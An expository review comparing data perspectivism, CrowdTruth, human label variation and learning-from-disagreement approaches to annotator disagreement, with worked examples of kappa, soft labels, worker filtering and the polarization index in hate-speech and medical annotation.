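# Valerio Basile's perspectivism compared with CrowdTruth, human label variation and learning from disagreement

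## How labels become "ground truth", and what the four groups reject

In supervised machine learning, a program learns to classify new examples from examples that people have already labelled. A hate-speech filter, for instance, learns from comments that readers have marked as hateful or harmless. Developers then test the program by comparing its answers with labels of the same kind. People who label the same example often disagree, and the usual practice is to reduce their answers to a single label and treat it as correct.

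Four groups of researchers reject that practice, at least as a default. Valerio Basile works on data perspectivism, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty on CrowdTruth, Barbara Plank on human label variation, and Massimo Poesio on learning from disagreement. The groups overlap a good deal in both people and ideas. They differ mostly over whether a disagreement is evidence about the example, the person who labelled it, or both.

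### From items to a gold label

An annotation project begins with a set of items, such as comments, sentences or images, and a list of permitted labels. The organisers write guidelines that define each label and recruit annotators to assign the labels. The annotators may be paid crowd workers, students, domain experts or sometimes the researchers themselves. Several annotators label each item independently. The organisers then measure how much the annotators agree and settle disagreements so that each item has one label, called the gold label. The full set of gold labels is called the gold standard or ground truth.

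Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a direct measurement at ground level rather than an interpretation of data collected from afar. They object that every ground truth in machine learning depends on somebody's choices about what to observe, which labels to allow and who assigns them. In one of their examples, researchers sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and trained a classifier that reached 74 per cent accuracy. They then sorted the same pixels into 5 coarser types, and a new classifier reached 92 per cent. Which scheme is right depends on what the map is for.

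Raw agreement is a poor measure of reliability, because two people who guess will still agree some of the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two annotators read 100 comments and each calls 30 of them offensive. They agree on 80: 20 that both call offensive and 60 that both call inoffensive. If each had labelled at random at the same 30 per cent rate, both would have said "offensive" with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 and "inoffensive" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Expected agreement is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means that 80 per cent agreement is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

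In 2009, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* described the rule then prevailing in computational linguistics, which was to keep a whole dataset if its kappa was above roughly 0.67 and otherwise discard all of it as unreliable. Under that rule, researchers would discard the 100 comments. When they keep a dataset, they settle disputed items by having an expert decide (adjudication), having the annotators talk until they agree, or taking the majority label. Poesio cowrote the standard guide to these agreement measures, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), with Artstein. It surveys kappa and related coefficients and suggests that those which count some disagreements as worse than others may suit many tasks better, though their values are even harder to interpret.

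### What a majority vote discards

If three out of five annotators call a comment offensive, majority vote stores it as "offensive", just as it would if all five had agreed. The stored label doesn't record that the vote was close or who was in the minority.

A soft label is a probability distribution over the possible labels, in the simplest case just the vote shares, here 0.6 offensive and 0.4 inoffensive. It preserves how the votes split but not who cast them. Two datasets could each contain a hundred comments that all split 3–2, and their soft labels would be identical. In one, the same two people dissent every time, which suggests that they have a different idea of what is offensive. In the other, the dissenters change from comment to comment, which suggests that the comments are borderline. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) shows in a worked table that different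 combinations of annotators' answers can likewise produce the same vote shares for fear and for anticipation. Only disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's answers as given under a persistent anonymous identifier, preserve the difference.

Reducing several annotators' labels to one, known as aggregation, remains the norm. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language, human–computer interaction and the ethics of AI. They call majority vote the standard practice, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) also describes it as the most common way to fix a final label. Munir, Mah and colleagues object that it silences minority views on matters such as toxicity. They discuss work in which the developer chooses the make-up of a "jury" of annotators and the model predicts the jury's verdict. In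 that work, using a different jury changed 14 per cent of toxicity classifications.

The review sorts papers by theme and doesn't count how many of them aggregate. For a count there is Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, who used a language model to extract annotation details from 1,603 papers in the main venues of natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software for human language. Their figures for 2022–2025 cover 1,901 annotation tasks:

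| How the paper resolved disagreement | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure described | 1,437 | 75.6% |
| Majority vote | 228 | 12.0% |
| Discussion until consensus | 105 | 5.5% |
| Expert adjudication | 42 | 2.2% |
| Third annotator | 27 | 1.4% |
| Soft labels | 11 | 0.6% |
| Weighted voting, other or mixed | 51 | 2.7% |

The top row is hard to interpret because it includes tasks with a single annotator and tasks where researchers averaged the ratings. Among the 464 tasks with a stated procedure, about half used majority vote and about 2 per cent used soft labels. The extraction is rough on this question, since the model's agreement with the human-made answer key was only 0.54 on Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa). Still, a ratio of twenty to one is probably too large for extraction errors to explain.

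### The four groups and their joint paper

Aroyo and Welty, computer scientists who studied crowdsourcing, made the case for CrowdTruth to a wide audience in a 2015 *AI Magazine* article against seven "myths" of annotation. Their method uses patterns of disagreement to measure how clear an item is, how good a worker is and how ambiguous a label is. Poesio, a computational linguist, came to the subject through coreference (which expressions in a text refer to the same thing) and was writing about annotators' disagreements over it by 2005. His later work covers training and testing models on conflicting labels.

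Plank works in natural language processing. She studied disagreement in part-of-speech tagging (marking words as nouns, verbs and so on) in 2014, and in 2022 proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to mistakes. Basile, at the University of Turin, works on hate speech and other subjective language. He announced the end of the gold standard in a 2020 paper built around a simulation. That paper led to data perspectivism, his programme for keeping annotators' differing views in the data, the model and the test.

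In August 2021, researchers from three of the four groups published a joint workshop paper, *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (Basile, Fell and colleagues, 2021), which argues against testing models on a single truth. Its eight authors include Basile, Plank and Poesio. Aroyo and Welty are not among them, but the paper cites their 2015 article as one of the early proposals to treat disagreement as information.

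The eight authors trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context. Annotators differ in experience and values, and these differences are small on matters of fact but "snowball" when opinions and sentiments are involved. Age, gender and cultural background explain some of this, but never all of it. Items can be ambiguous in their words or grammar, sometimes on purpose, as in jokes, poetry and political speech, and some items deserve more than one label. Context covers the moment of annotation, since the same person may lose concentration or answer the same question differently on another day. All this assumes a properly designed and supervised task, so the paper does not defend careless labelling. It offers little beyond early work by Basile and his colleagues on how to tell the three sources apart in a particular 3–2 vote, and the four groups later disagree on this point.

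Disagreement is expected in hate speech annotation, but the paper claims it is also extensive and systematic in tasks that look objective. It cites studies of coreference, part-of-speech tagging, word sense disambiguation (deciding which meaning of "bank" a sentence uses) and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom).

Basile and colleagues therefore propose soft evaluation. Hard evaluation counts how often a model's answer matches the gold label, while soft evaluation compares the model's probabilities with the annotators' distribution. One measure is cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, where p is the share of annotators who chose a label, q is the probability the model gave it, and lower is better. On the comment that split annotators 3–2, a model that gives "offensive" a probability of 0.6 scores 0.67, and a model that gives it 0.99 scores 1.85. Hard evaluation marks both as correct.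 Basile and colleagues also describe a more radical option from Basile's own work, in which a model must predict each annotator's labels separately. They cite machine translation as a precedent, since researchers there have long scored systems against several reference translations because a sentence can have more than one good translation.

### The case for cleaner labels

Some disagreement is plainly error, and some questions have a right answer. Kunilovskaya and colleagues had annotators read papers and record details such as whether each paper stated the ages of its own annotators. They adjudicated when these readers disagreed, and a soft label for that question would have served no purpose. Voting also removes measurable variation. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed more closely with the majority label of three human coders than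 with individual coders, by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha. This could happen because individual coders make stray mistakes or because the outvoted coder held a different view, so the result alone is weak evidence for either explanation.

The joint paper replies directly to two proposals for cleaner tests. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) is the more recent. Models had matched or passed human scores on the popular benchmarks while still failing simple checks of the same skills. Bowman and Dahl want benchmarks with reliable labels and fewer artefacts, which are accidental clues that let a model find the answer without the skill being tested. They accept that some disagreement is legitimate. For example, most speakers of US English would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have counted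 a burrito as a sandwich. They also cite a finding that about 20 per cent of examples across several entailment datasets are significantly ambiguous. This finding lends some support to the joint paper's claim about objective tasks.

They worry that on such items a model can outscore every individual person without understanding anything better. A person answers with her own reading, while the model can learn from the training data which reading most annotators pick.

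Beigman Klebanov and Beigman had used a mathematical model to reach a stricter conclusion. The model assumes that every item is either easy, so that all annotators agree, or hard, so that each annotator in effect flips a coin. Kappa then roughly estimates the share of easy items, so even a respectable kappa of 0.8 means that about a fifth of the data is hard. Annotators also agree on some hard items by chance, since two coin flips often match. With two annotators, 1,000 items and 100 disagreements, as many as 125 of the 900 agreements could be due to chance (at 95 per cent confidence), and one program could then get 35 more answers right than another by luck.

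They propose testing only on items where all annotators agree, and publishing an estimate of the remaining noise. More annotators help. If five people are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, the estimated noise is at most 5 per cent, even though kappa over the whole set may be only about 0.64. Linguists can still study the hard items as problems for theory, because current theory doesn't determine their correct labels.

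Basile and colleagues object to both proposals for the same reasons. Removing disagreement discards information along with the noise, and it is unnecessary because ways of scoring against several answers already exist. Scores may go up, but the cleaned test no longer reflects what the task is like.

This reply to Bowman and Dahl partly misses their position, because they offer two ways to handle legitimate disagreement. One is to discard the ambiguous items. The other is soft evaluation, in which models predict the distribution of labels that trustworthy annotators assign, and for this they cite earlier work by Poesio. Their reservation is the cost, which they estimate at more than $1 million for ten labels on each of 500,000 examples. Small panels are cheaper but imprecise. If four-fifths of all possible annotators would call a comment offensive, a random panel of five still splits 3–2 in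 that direction about one time in five. The joint paper doesn't discuss how imprecise a soft label from five people is.

The dispute with Beigman Klebanov and Beigman goes deeper, because it concerns what annotators do when they face a hard item. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model the annotator as flipping a coin, and there is some evidence for this. When annotators in an earlier study of metaphor reviewed their own work after four to eight weeks, they retracted some of their markings. Basile and colleagues accept that people waver like this and class it under context. But Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also cite a finding that a classifier trained on one annotator's labels agreed much better with that annotator's other labels than with somebody else's, and no classifier can learn to predict a fair coin. Their model can explain the finding if each annotator's coin has its own bias, which they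 allow. However, a bias that belongs to one person and persists from item to item is information about that person, and a test set made up only of unanimous items leaves it out.

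## CrowdTruth and Poesio: disagreement as information about the item

Aroyo and Welty developed CrowdTruth while gathering data to adapt Watson, IBM's question-answering system, to medicine. Their annotators read sentences with two highlighted terms and chose the relation each sentence expressed between the terms, such as "treats", "causes" or "side effect". The annotators often disagreed, even though this task, called relation extraction, looks like a matter of fact.

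Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, blame the usual response to such disagreement on seven myths: that every example has one true interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per example is enough, that experts annotate better, that all examples count equally, and that a finished dataset stays valid forever. They trace most of the others to the first.

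### One truth, bad disagreement and better experts

Their counterexample to "one truth" is a sentence reporting signs of a fibrous disease in patients with severe kidney failure who had received gadolinium agents, which doctors use as contrast dyes in scans. Some annotators chose the label "causes" and others "side effect". In the medical vocabulary that supplied the labels, "causes" means strict, sufficient causation, while "side effect" means only that a drug may bring the condition about. Neither experts nor lay people could reliably tell which of the two a sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty conclude that the correct label is a matter of opinion. The evidence also fits the more modest conclusion that the labels are at fault, because they rely on a distinction that medical prose doesn't make.

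Two sentences about antibiotics and typhus illustrate CrowdTruth's case that disagreement is useful. One calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and every annotator chose "treats". The other says that antibiotics were scarce in the Second World War, so people used the insecticide DDT against the insects that carry typhus. This sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, and the annotators split between "treats" and "prevents". A program that learns from wording should give more weight to sentences like the first, and its developers can identify them from the votes.

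Aroyo and Welty compared medical specialists with 30 crowd workers per sentence. The experts agreed on only 30 per cent of the sentences. The crowd's answers covered 91 per cent of the experts' annotations, but high coverage is to be expected when 30 people may each tick several relations, because together they will tick most of the plausible ones. Where the experts did agree, the crowd's most popular answer matched theirs 95 per cent of the time. Averaged over twelve relations, the crowd's accuracy was 0.81 and the experts' 0.79, but the crowd led only because of the vague relation "associated with", on which it scored 0.87 and the experts 0.31. Over the other eleven, the experts averaged 0.84 and the crowd 0.80, so the crowd was roughly as good as the experts and probably not better.

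The experts typically erred by drawing on their medical knowledge when the sentence itself did not state the relation. For example, one sentence describes a physician as the first to identify "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease. Experts marked "causes" because they knew that haemophilia causes the disease. The crowd read the words literally and marked no relation, which is more useful for a program that has to learn how sentences express causes.

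### From votes to scores

CrowdTruth turns each worker's answer to a sentence into a vector, a row of ones and zeros with one place for each relation and two more for "none" and "other". Adding up the workers' vectors gives the sentence vector, which is simply the vote count for each option. The central measure, the sentence-relation score, is the cosine of the angle between the sentence vector and a vector that contains only the relation in question:

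score for relation r = votes for r / √(sum of the squared votes for every option)

A sentence's clarity is its highest such score. In one example from Aroyo and Welty, all 13 votes went to "symptom", so the clarity is 13/√169 = 1. In another, 4 votes went to "causes", 3 to "associated with" and 4 to "other", so the clarity is 4/√(16 + 9 + 16) = 4/√41, or about 0.62. Clear sentences then count for more in training, and a program loses less in testing for a mistake on an unclear sentence.

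Aroyo and Welty treat the score as the probability that the sentence expresses the relation, but it behaves differently from a vote share. If 15 workers split 12–3, the majority's share is 0.80 and its score is 0.97, so a sentence can count as very clear even when a fifth of the workers dissent. Summing the workers' answers also loses information about whether and how they disagreed. If 14 workers all agree and tick both "causes" and "side effect", each relation scores 0.71. Each relation also scores 0.71 if seven workers tick only "causes" and the other seven tick only "side effect".

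These scores need many workers per sentence. In an experiment with 30 sentences, the relative popularity of the relations looked the same with 20 workers per sentence as with 30, but different with 10. In further trials, 15 was the lowest number that gave stable results, though Aroyo and Welty expect this to vary with the subject. Because the comparison added up votes over all the sentences, it is better evidence that the overall mix of relations stabilizes than that each sentence's distribution does. In *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, including Aroyo and Welty, later settled on 15 workers for medical relations and for events in news, 10 for describing sounds and 7 for identifying events in tweets.

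### Whom the worker filter removes

Some disagreement comes from people who click at random, and CrowdTruth uses two scores to find them. The first compares a worker's vector for each sentence with the sum of the other workers' vectors, using cosine, and averages the results. The second is the worker's average agreement with each fellow worker. Aroyo and Welty label a worker as low quality if the worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other individual worker. They set aside the least clear sentences beforehand so that workers aren't penalised for being assigned them. They report that the scores are more than 90 per cent effective at identifying low-quality workers, but give no figure for how many sincere dissenters this filtering removes.

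Dumitrache and colleagues state that the aim is not to punish disagreement with the majority, but their scoring may still remove a coherent minority. The wording of the 2015 rule suggests that such a minority should be safe, because its members agree with one another. Suppose, however, that 15 workers label the same sentences and three of them always choose a different relation from the other twelve. Each of the three scores 0.16 against the rest of the crowd, while each member of the majority scores 0.96. Each of the three also agrees with only 2 of 14 colleagues, which gives an average agreement of 0.14, compared with 0.79 for the majority. Dumitrache and colleagues mark workers as spammers if their scores fall outside the standard deviation for the task. If that means one standard deviation below the mean, the rule would remove all three. In this simplified setting, it would remove any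 bloc smaller than half the crowd.

In real data, spammers and ordinary mistakes widen the spread of scores, so the filter would probably keep a group that dissents only occasionally. Dumitrache and colleagues also check a sample of cases by hand. A lone dissenter has less protection, because neither score distinguishes a sincere person with an unusual reading from a careless one. A haematologist in the crowd who kept marking relations because she knew them to be true would look much like a spammer. Removing her may even help when teaching a program to read medical sentences literally. But if the question were whether a joke is offensive, removing her would discard evidence about what some people find offensive.

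CrowdTruth thus uses what it learns about workers mainly to decide whose votes to trust.

### Poesio: ambiguity that annotators don't notice

Poesio reached a similar position through linguistics but made a narrower claim about truth. In *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, Poesio and Artstein (2005) studied anaphora, expressions such as "it" and "that" which refer to something mentioned earlier. In one of their dialogues about rail freight, a speaker explains that a boxcar has a bad wheel and that people will start "fixing that at midnight". "That" could mean the wheel or the boxcar. Researchers usually took disagreements over cases like this as a sign that the annotation scheme needed repair. Poesio and Artstein thought no scheme could remove them, because the dialogue itself is ambiguous.

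Poesio and Artstein had 18 students at the University of Essex link each expression in a dialogue to whatever it referred to. The students could mark more than one link if the reference was ambiguous. At least one student did so for 15 of the 72 expressions in the first half and 8 of the 76 in the second. On those 15 expressions, the students marked an ambiguity in only 55 of 270 judgments, or about one in five. Asking people to flag ambiguity therefore misses much of it, and comparing many people's answers is a better way to find it. This approach still allows for a true answer, since the speaker may well have meant one particular thing and failed to make it clear.

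### Training on soft labels

Poesio's later work examines what a model gains from learning these disagreements. *Scaling and Disagreements* (Uma, Almanea and Poesio, 2022) reproduces a blurred photograph of a deer that received 33 votes for "dog", 13 for "deer" and 4 for "horse". Training on the majority label pushes a model towards complete certainty that the picture shows a dog. Training on a soft label of 0.66, 0.26 and 0.08 pushes the model only until its probabilities match the votes. The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is also used in soft evaluation.

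Researchers can also derive the soft label by passing the votes through a softmax function, which leaves some probability on labels that nobody chose, or by using a statistical model that gives less weight to annotators it estimates to be less reliable. They can also use both types of label by training a model with two outputs, one on the gold label and the other on the soft label, to reduce the sum of their errors.

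*Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021), whose six authors include Poesio and Plank, compared these approaches with training on gold labels, majority votes and filtered data. It used six datasets and repeated each training run 10 or 30 times. The table gives results for the five datasets that had gold labels for training. The "soft" figures come from one typical soft-label method, and "both" is the model with two outputs.

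| Task | Median labels per item | Accuracy (%): gold / soft / both | Cross-entropy (lower is better): gold / soft / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 5 | 89.1 / 80.0 / 90.1 | 3.35 / 1.28 / 1.38 |
| Medical relations (CrowdTruth data) | 15 | 84.9 / 75.5 / 85.4 | 0.57 / 0.31 / 0.57 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 61.4 / 60.7 / 61.4 | 0.77 / 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Outdoor scenes (LabelMe) | 3 | 97.2 / 84.7 / 96.8 | 5.16 / 1.64 / 1.64 |
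| Small photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 51 | 65.6 / 66.6 / 62.3 | 2.61 / 1.11 / 4.03 |

Whether gold or soft training scores better depends largely on the test. Gold training usually scores higher when the test counts matches with gold labels, and soft training scores higher when the test compares distributions. This is almost inevitable, because each model does best on the kind of answer it was trained to give.

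Surprisingly, soft labels won even on accuracy in the last row. Another crowd-only method, which treats each vote as a separate training example, reached 68.5 per cent. Uma and colleagues conclude that soft labels can beat gold labels when a dataset is large and has many judgments per item from good annotators. That is plausible, but among their datasets only CIFAR-10H clearly supports it. Its creators had also removed everyone who matched the gold labels less than 75 per cent of the time, so the best result for training without gold labels still relied on them to select annotators.

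Combining gold and soft labels worked best for part-of-speech tagging, where it raised accuracy by one point, a statistically significant gain, and produced a distribution much closer to the annotators'. The gain in accuracy was too small to be significant on medical relations and entailment, and accuracy fell on both image datasets, LabelMe and CIFAR-10H. Uma and colleagues suggest that soft labels help a gold-trained model only if there are enough votes to be reliable and the votes add information to the gold label. LabelMe has too few votes per picture, and almost all the annotators in CIFAR-10H agree with the gold label.

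On CrowdTruth's own medical data, labels derived from its scores matched the expert's verdict on 80.5 per cent of sentences, compared with 74.6 per cent for majority vote. Its developers had tried several cut-offs for how high a score must be to count as a "yes", which may account for part of the gain. They also measured accuracy against a single expert per sentence, although CrowdTruth's founders doubt that experts are better than the crowd.

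The experiments also bear on Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's idea of setting hard items aside. Dropping items with below-average agreement from the training data hurt performance in nearly every case, the one exception being LabelMe with majority-vote labels. On part-of-speech tagging, it cut accuracy from 89.1 to 79.8 per cent. This counts against filtering the training data, but not against their proposal for cleaner tests, because Uma and colleagues did not filter the tests.

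### Overlap, ambiguity and bias

Not all of this disagreement is informative. The sixth dataset comes from Phrase Detectives, an online game in which players annotate anaphora. Players disagreed on 64 per cent of its items, but in a sample that Poesio and his colleagues analysed, most of the disagreement came from interface problems, such as badly delimited phrases. In LabelMe, the disagreement comes from the label set. Annotators must choose one of eight categories, including "street", "inside city" and "tall building", and many pictures fit all three. When Uma and colleagues merged the eight into three broader categories, the majority's agreement with the gold labels rose from 77 to 95 per cent.

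In their 2022 study, Uma and colleagues asked whether a model could adapt to such differences by itself. They added a component that learns a "temperature" for each item, a multiplier that makes the model's probabilities more even or more peaked. Because the component receives the item but no information about the annotator, it should help when disagreement can be predicted from the item and fail when it depends on who is answering.

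Accuracy on LabelMe rose from 85.0 to 86.3 per cent, a significant gain, and the component's certainty was lowest for streets, city scenes and tall buildings. Accuracy barely changed on the two datasets with much linguistic ambiguity. Cross-entropy improved on the Phrase Detectives data and worsened on part-of-speech tagging. Results also worsened on ArMIS, a set of Arabic tweets that a liberal, a moderate and a conservative annotator had labelled as misogynistic or not.

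Uma and colleagues suggest that temperature suits random noise but not bias (patterns that belong to particular annotators), with ambiguity somewhere in between. The evidence is thin, with only one clear dataset each for overlap and bias. The largest loss of accuracy, from 66.6 to 63.9 per cent, came on CIFAR-10H, where the problem is blurred pictures rather than annotator bias, so a drop in performance does not prove bias. ArMIS is still an important addition because the 2021 comparison deliberately left out subjective tasks. That comparison's favourable results for soft labels concern questions such as whether a word is a noun, and do not necessarily carry over to whether a tweet is sexist.

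### How many raters, and which ones

Turner's *New Google Framework Challenges AI Benchmarking Norms* reports on *Forest vs Tree*, a later study of how many raters each item needs, which Google researchers carried out with Deepak Pandita and Christopher Homan of the Rochester Institute of Technology. Using data on toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, they simulated dividing a fixed number of annotations among either many items with few raters each or fewer items with more raters. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few for a repeatable result, and more than ten were often necessary. The best split depends on the measure, since adding items can be more useful for measuring accuracy against the majority label, while adding raters is more useful for capturing the full spread of opinion. With a good split, about 1,000 annotations can be enough, for example 100 items with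 ten raters each.

This work still uses disagreement to learn about the item. It treats raters as a sample from a population, so adding raters gives a better estimate of how that population would divide over the item.

*DICES Dataset* (2023), whose first author is Aroyo, introduces DICES (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) and criticises safety research for neglecting differences between populations. According to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models simulate human answers, the larger DICES collection contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. Its 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged whether the last reply was unsafe, with about 72 answers to each question. The data include each rater's country, age bracket, gender and education. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation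 Format for Responsible AI* (2024) also lists race, and describes differences of opinion in DICES as diversity rather than bias.

On those figures, the average rater judged around 400 of the 990 conversations, whereas the average worker on the CrowdTruth medical data labelled 49 of 975 sentences. Two of these workers who shared an unusual view would seldom have labelled the same sentence. In DICES, researchers can follow a person or a group across hundreds of items, and they need to, because they can learn little about groups from a single conversation. If 36 Americans and 36 Indians rate it and opinion is evenly divided, a gap of up to about 23 percentage points between the countries could easily be due to chance.

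DICES therefore shifts attention from the item to the rater, but mainly to the rater's demographic group. Two women of the same age, country and education can still disagree about what is unsafe. Basile and his colleagues have instead tried grouping annotators by how they answer.

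## Basile's perspectivism: disagreement as information about the annotator

Basile's approach grew out of work on hate speech with Sohail Akhtar and Viviana Patti, his colleagues at the University of Turin. They suspected that people with similar backgrounds would judge a hostile tweet similarly. Crowdsourcing platforms rarely give researchers any information about the people who label their data, so the three used the labels themselves to look for groups of annotators.

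### The polarization index

An item has a high polarization index when annotators agree with the rest of their group but the groups disagree with each other. The index starts from a simple measure of agreement. For a yes-or-no question, it is

a = (difference between the yes and no votes / total votes)²

If everyone gives the same answer, a is 1, and if the votes split evenly, a is 0. For two groups of annotators, the index is then

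P = (average of a within each group) × (1 − a for all the annotators together)

Suppose three people in one group call a tweet hateful and three in the other call it harmless. Each group agrees perfectly, overall agreement is 0, and P is 1. If the first group instead splits 2–1 for hateful and the second 2–1 for harmless, the total is still 3–3, so the soft label is the same, but P drops to 0.11.

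When the researchers don't know which annotators belong together, they try every way of dividing them in two and keep the division with the highest average index. CrowdTruth's worker filter may remove a small bloc of consistent dissenters, whereas this search can put them in their own group. The search will find a best division even among annotators who answer at random, so finding two groups is not evidence that their backgrounds differ. It becomes slow for large crowds because each extra annotator roughly doubles the number of possible divisions.

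In *A New Measure of Polarization in the Annotation of Hate Speech*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2019) used the index to reduce the influence of polarizing tweets on training, much as CrowdTruth gives less weight to unclear sentences. A year later they tried to learn from the polarization instead.

### A classifier for each group

In *Modeling Annotator Perspective and Polarized Opinions to Improve Hate Speech Detection*, Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2020) took a majority vote within each group of annotators, which gave them two sets of gold labels for the same tweets. They trained a separate classifier on each set. A third, "inclusive" classifier labels a tweet hateful if either group's classifier does.

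The table compares these with a baseline trained on the majority vote of all annotators. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are labeled hateful in the gold data, and recall is the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two.

| Dataset | Baseline: precision / recall / F1 | Group 1: F1 | Group 2: F1 | Inclusive: precision / recall / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism (6,361 English tweets) | 0.81 / 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 / 0.94 / 0.78 |
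| Racism (the same tweets) | 0.85 / 0.19 / 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.61 / 0.54 |
| Homophobia (1,859 Italian tweets) | 0.42 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.50 / 0.37 |

The inclusive classifier beat the baseline on F1 every time, though on sexism one group's classifier did better than both. The inclusive classifier found many more of the hateful tweets than the baseline but also raised more false alarms. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly due to its design, since it flags every tweet that either group's classifier flags and so flags more than each does alone. They did not compare it with a single classifier set to flag tweets more readily, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the groups' perspectives. The racism result is also uncertain because the test set contains only about 20 racist tweets.

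### The Brexit tweets

These experiments could not show whether the groups in the labels matched any real social division. Akhtar, Basile and Patti tested this in *Whose Opinions Matter?* (2021) by recruiting annotators whose backgrounds they knew. Three were Muslims of immigrant background (the "target" group), and three were researchers of western background (the "control" group). All six labelled the same 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech, aggressiveness, offensiveness and stereotypes. The tweets were from June 2016 and mentioned topics such as immigration and Islam.

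On hate speech, kappa ranged from 0.41 to 0.66 between members of the same group and from 0.20 to 0.28 between members of different groups. The known division had an average polarization index of 0.14, and no other way of dividing the six people scored above 0.09. The known division also ranked first for aggressiveness and offensiveness, and narrowly missed ranking first for stereotypes. This is good evidence that the search can recover a real division, though from only six people.

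The groups split completely on 62 tweets, and in every case the target group saw hate speech and the control group did not. One of these tweets described a refugee as a murdering savage and a terrorist. Complete splits went the same way in 49 of 50 cases for offensiveness, but in only 7 of 12 for stereotypes. The six annotators unanimously labelled only 13 tweets as hateful.

A majority vote cannot settle a 3–3 split. A seventh annotator from either group would probably have tipped most of the 62 tweets the same way, so choosing that annotator would in effect decide whether those tweets count as hate speech. This matters a good deal because only 106 tweets in the dataset are hateful under the aggregated labels.

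The reason the groups differ is less clear. The control annotators were both Western and experienced in linguistic annotation, and they may have applied the guidelines more narrowly. With three people in each group, the study can't separate the effect of background from that of training.

The classifier trained on the target group's labels reached an F1 of 0.74 on hate speech, compared with 0.51 for the control group's classifier, 0.68 for the baseline and 0.73 for the inclusive one. It also slightly outperformed the inclusive classifier on aggressiveness and offensiveness. Adding the control group's view brought little benefit, probably because that group rarely saw hate that the target group had missed. The test set had only 168 tweets, so the small differences don't mean much.

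Akhtar and colleagues also say it was unfair to score their models on aggregated labels, since they had built the models to represent different perspectives.

### Basile's three propositions and his simulation

Basile (2020), in *It’s the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, had already proposed a remedy. He calls a task subjective if factors to do with the judges, rather than the language they are judging, inherently influence their answers. On an objective task, the answer depends only on the item, so people should agree apart from a little noise. When people disagree about what is offensive, Basile argues, all of them are correct. He puts forward three propositions:

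1. Labels that differ because opinions differ should count equally in a gold standard.
2. Researchers should always publish manually annotated data with all the individual labels.
3. Researchers should test models for highly subjective tasks against those individual labels.

Poesio's ambiguous boxcar sentence is hard to place in this scheme, because people who read "that" differently are not expressing different values and have not necessarily made a mistake.

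Basile illustrated the third proposition with a simulation in which ten artificial annotators, in two groups of five, labelled 1,000 items as 0 or 1. "Difficulty" set the chance that an annotator made a mistake, and "subjectivity" set the chance that the label depended on the annotator's group. Basile varied each from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.1, ran every combination ten times and trained a small neural network on each dataset. He also added noise to the items, so that the expected accuracy was about 80 per cent even with no difficulty or subjectivity.

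With majority-vote labels, accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but this relationship weakened as subjectivity increased. A low score could therefore mean either that the task was hard or that the annotators held different views. Basile then trained and tested a separate classifier on each annotator's labels and averaged the ten accuracies. This average tracked difficulty much more closely than majority-vote accuracy did.

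If two groups of equal size give opposite answers, their votes tie, and the gold label depends on a few random mistakes or on the rule for breaking ties. An annotator's own labels don't have this problem. But averaging ten scores also smooths out random variation, which probably explains part of the improvement.

Basile offers the simulation as an illustration, and it can't prove much about real tasks because he built the two groups into it and made members of the same group differ only through error. If real disagreement has this structure, scoring each annotator separately will help to distinguish difficulty from subjectivity. The Brexit annotators did divide into two groups, but kappa within those groups was never above 0.66, and it would be odd to attribute all the remaining disagreement to error.

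### From hate speech to medicine

In the same paper, Basile placed part-of-speech tagging near the objective end of the scale. Annotators disagree about tags too, but he thought this was usually because they made mistakes or read the rules differently, not because of "heartfelt disagreement".

His programme soon broadened. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, describe a spectrum on which no task is wholly subjective or objective. They cite low agreement among doctors, such as a kappa of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile published a revised version under the same title in 2023. One of their examples is a study in which 13 experts diagnosed 427 radiological images, and none agreed with the majority on more than 89 per cent of cases.

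These figures show that doctors disagree, but not that they are all correct. Whether a patient has a tumour doesn't depend on the radiologist's values. Cabitza and colleagues argue for keeping the outvoted labels because, on complex cases, most raters may be wrong and the real experts may be in the minority. This differs from the argument for hate speech, where the outvoted annotator holds a legitimate opinion. Acting on the medical argument requires finding out which raters are reliable, and the 2021 version suggests weighting their contributions accordingly, which brings perspectivism close to CrowdTruth.

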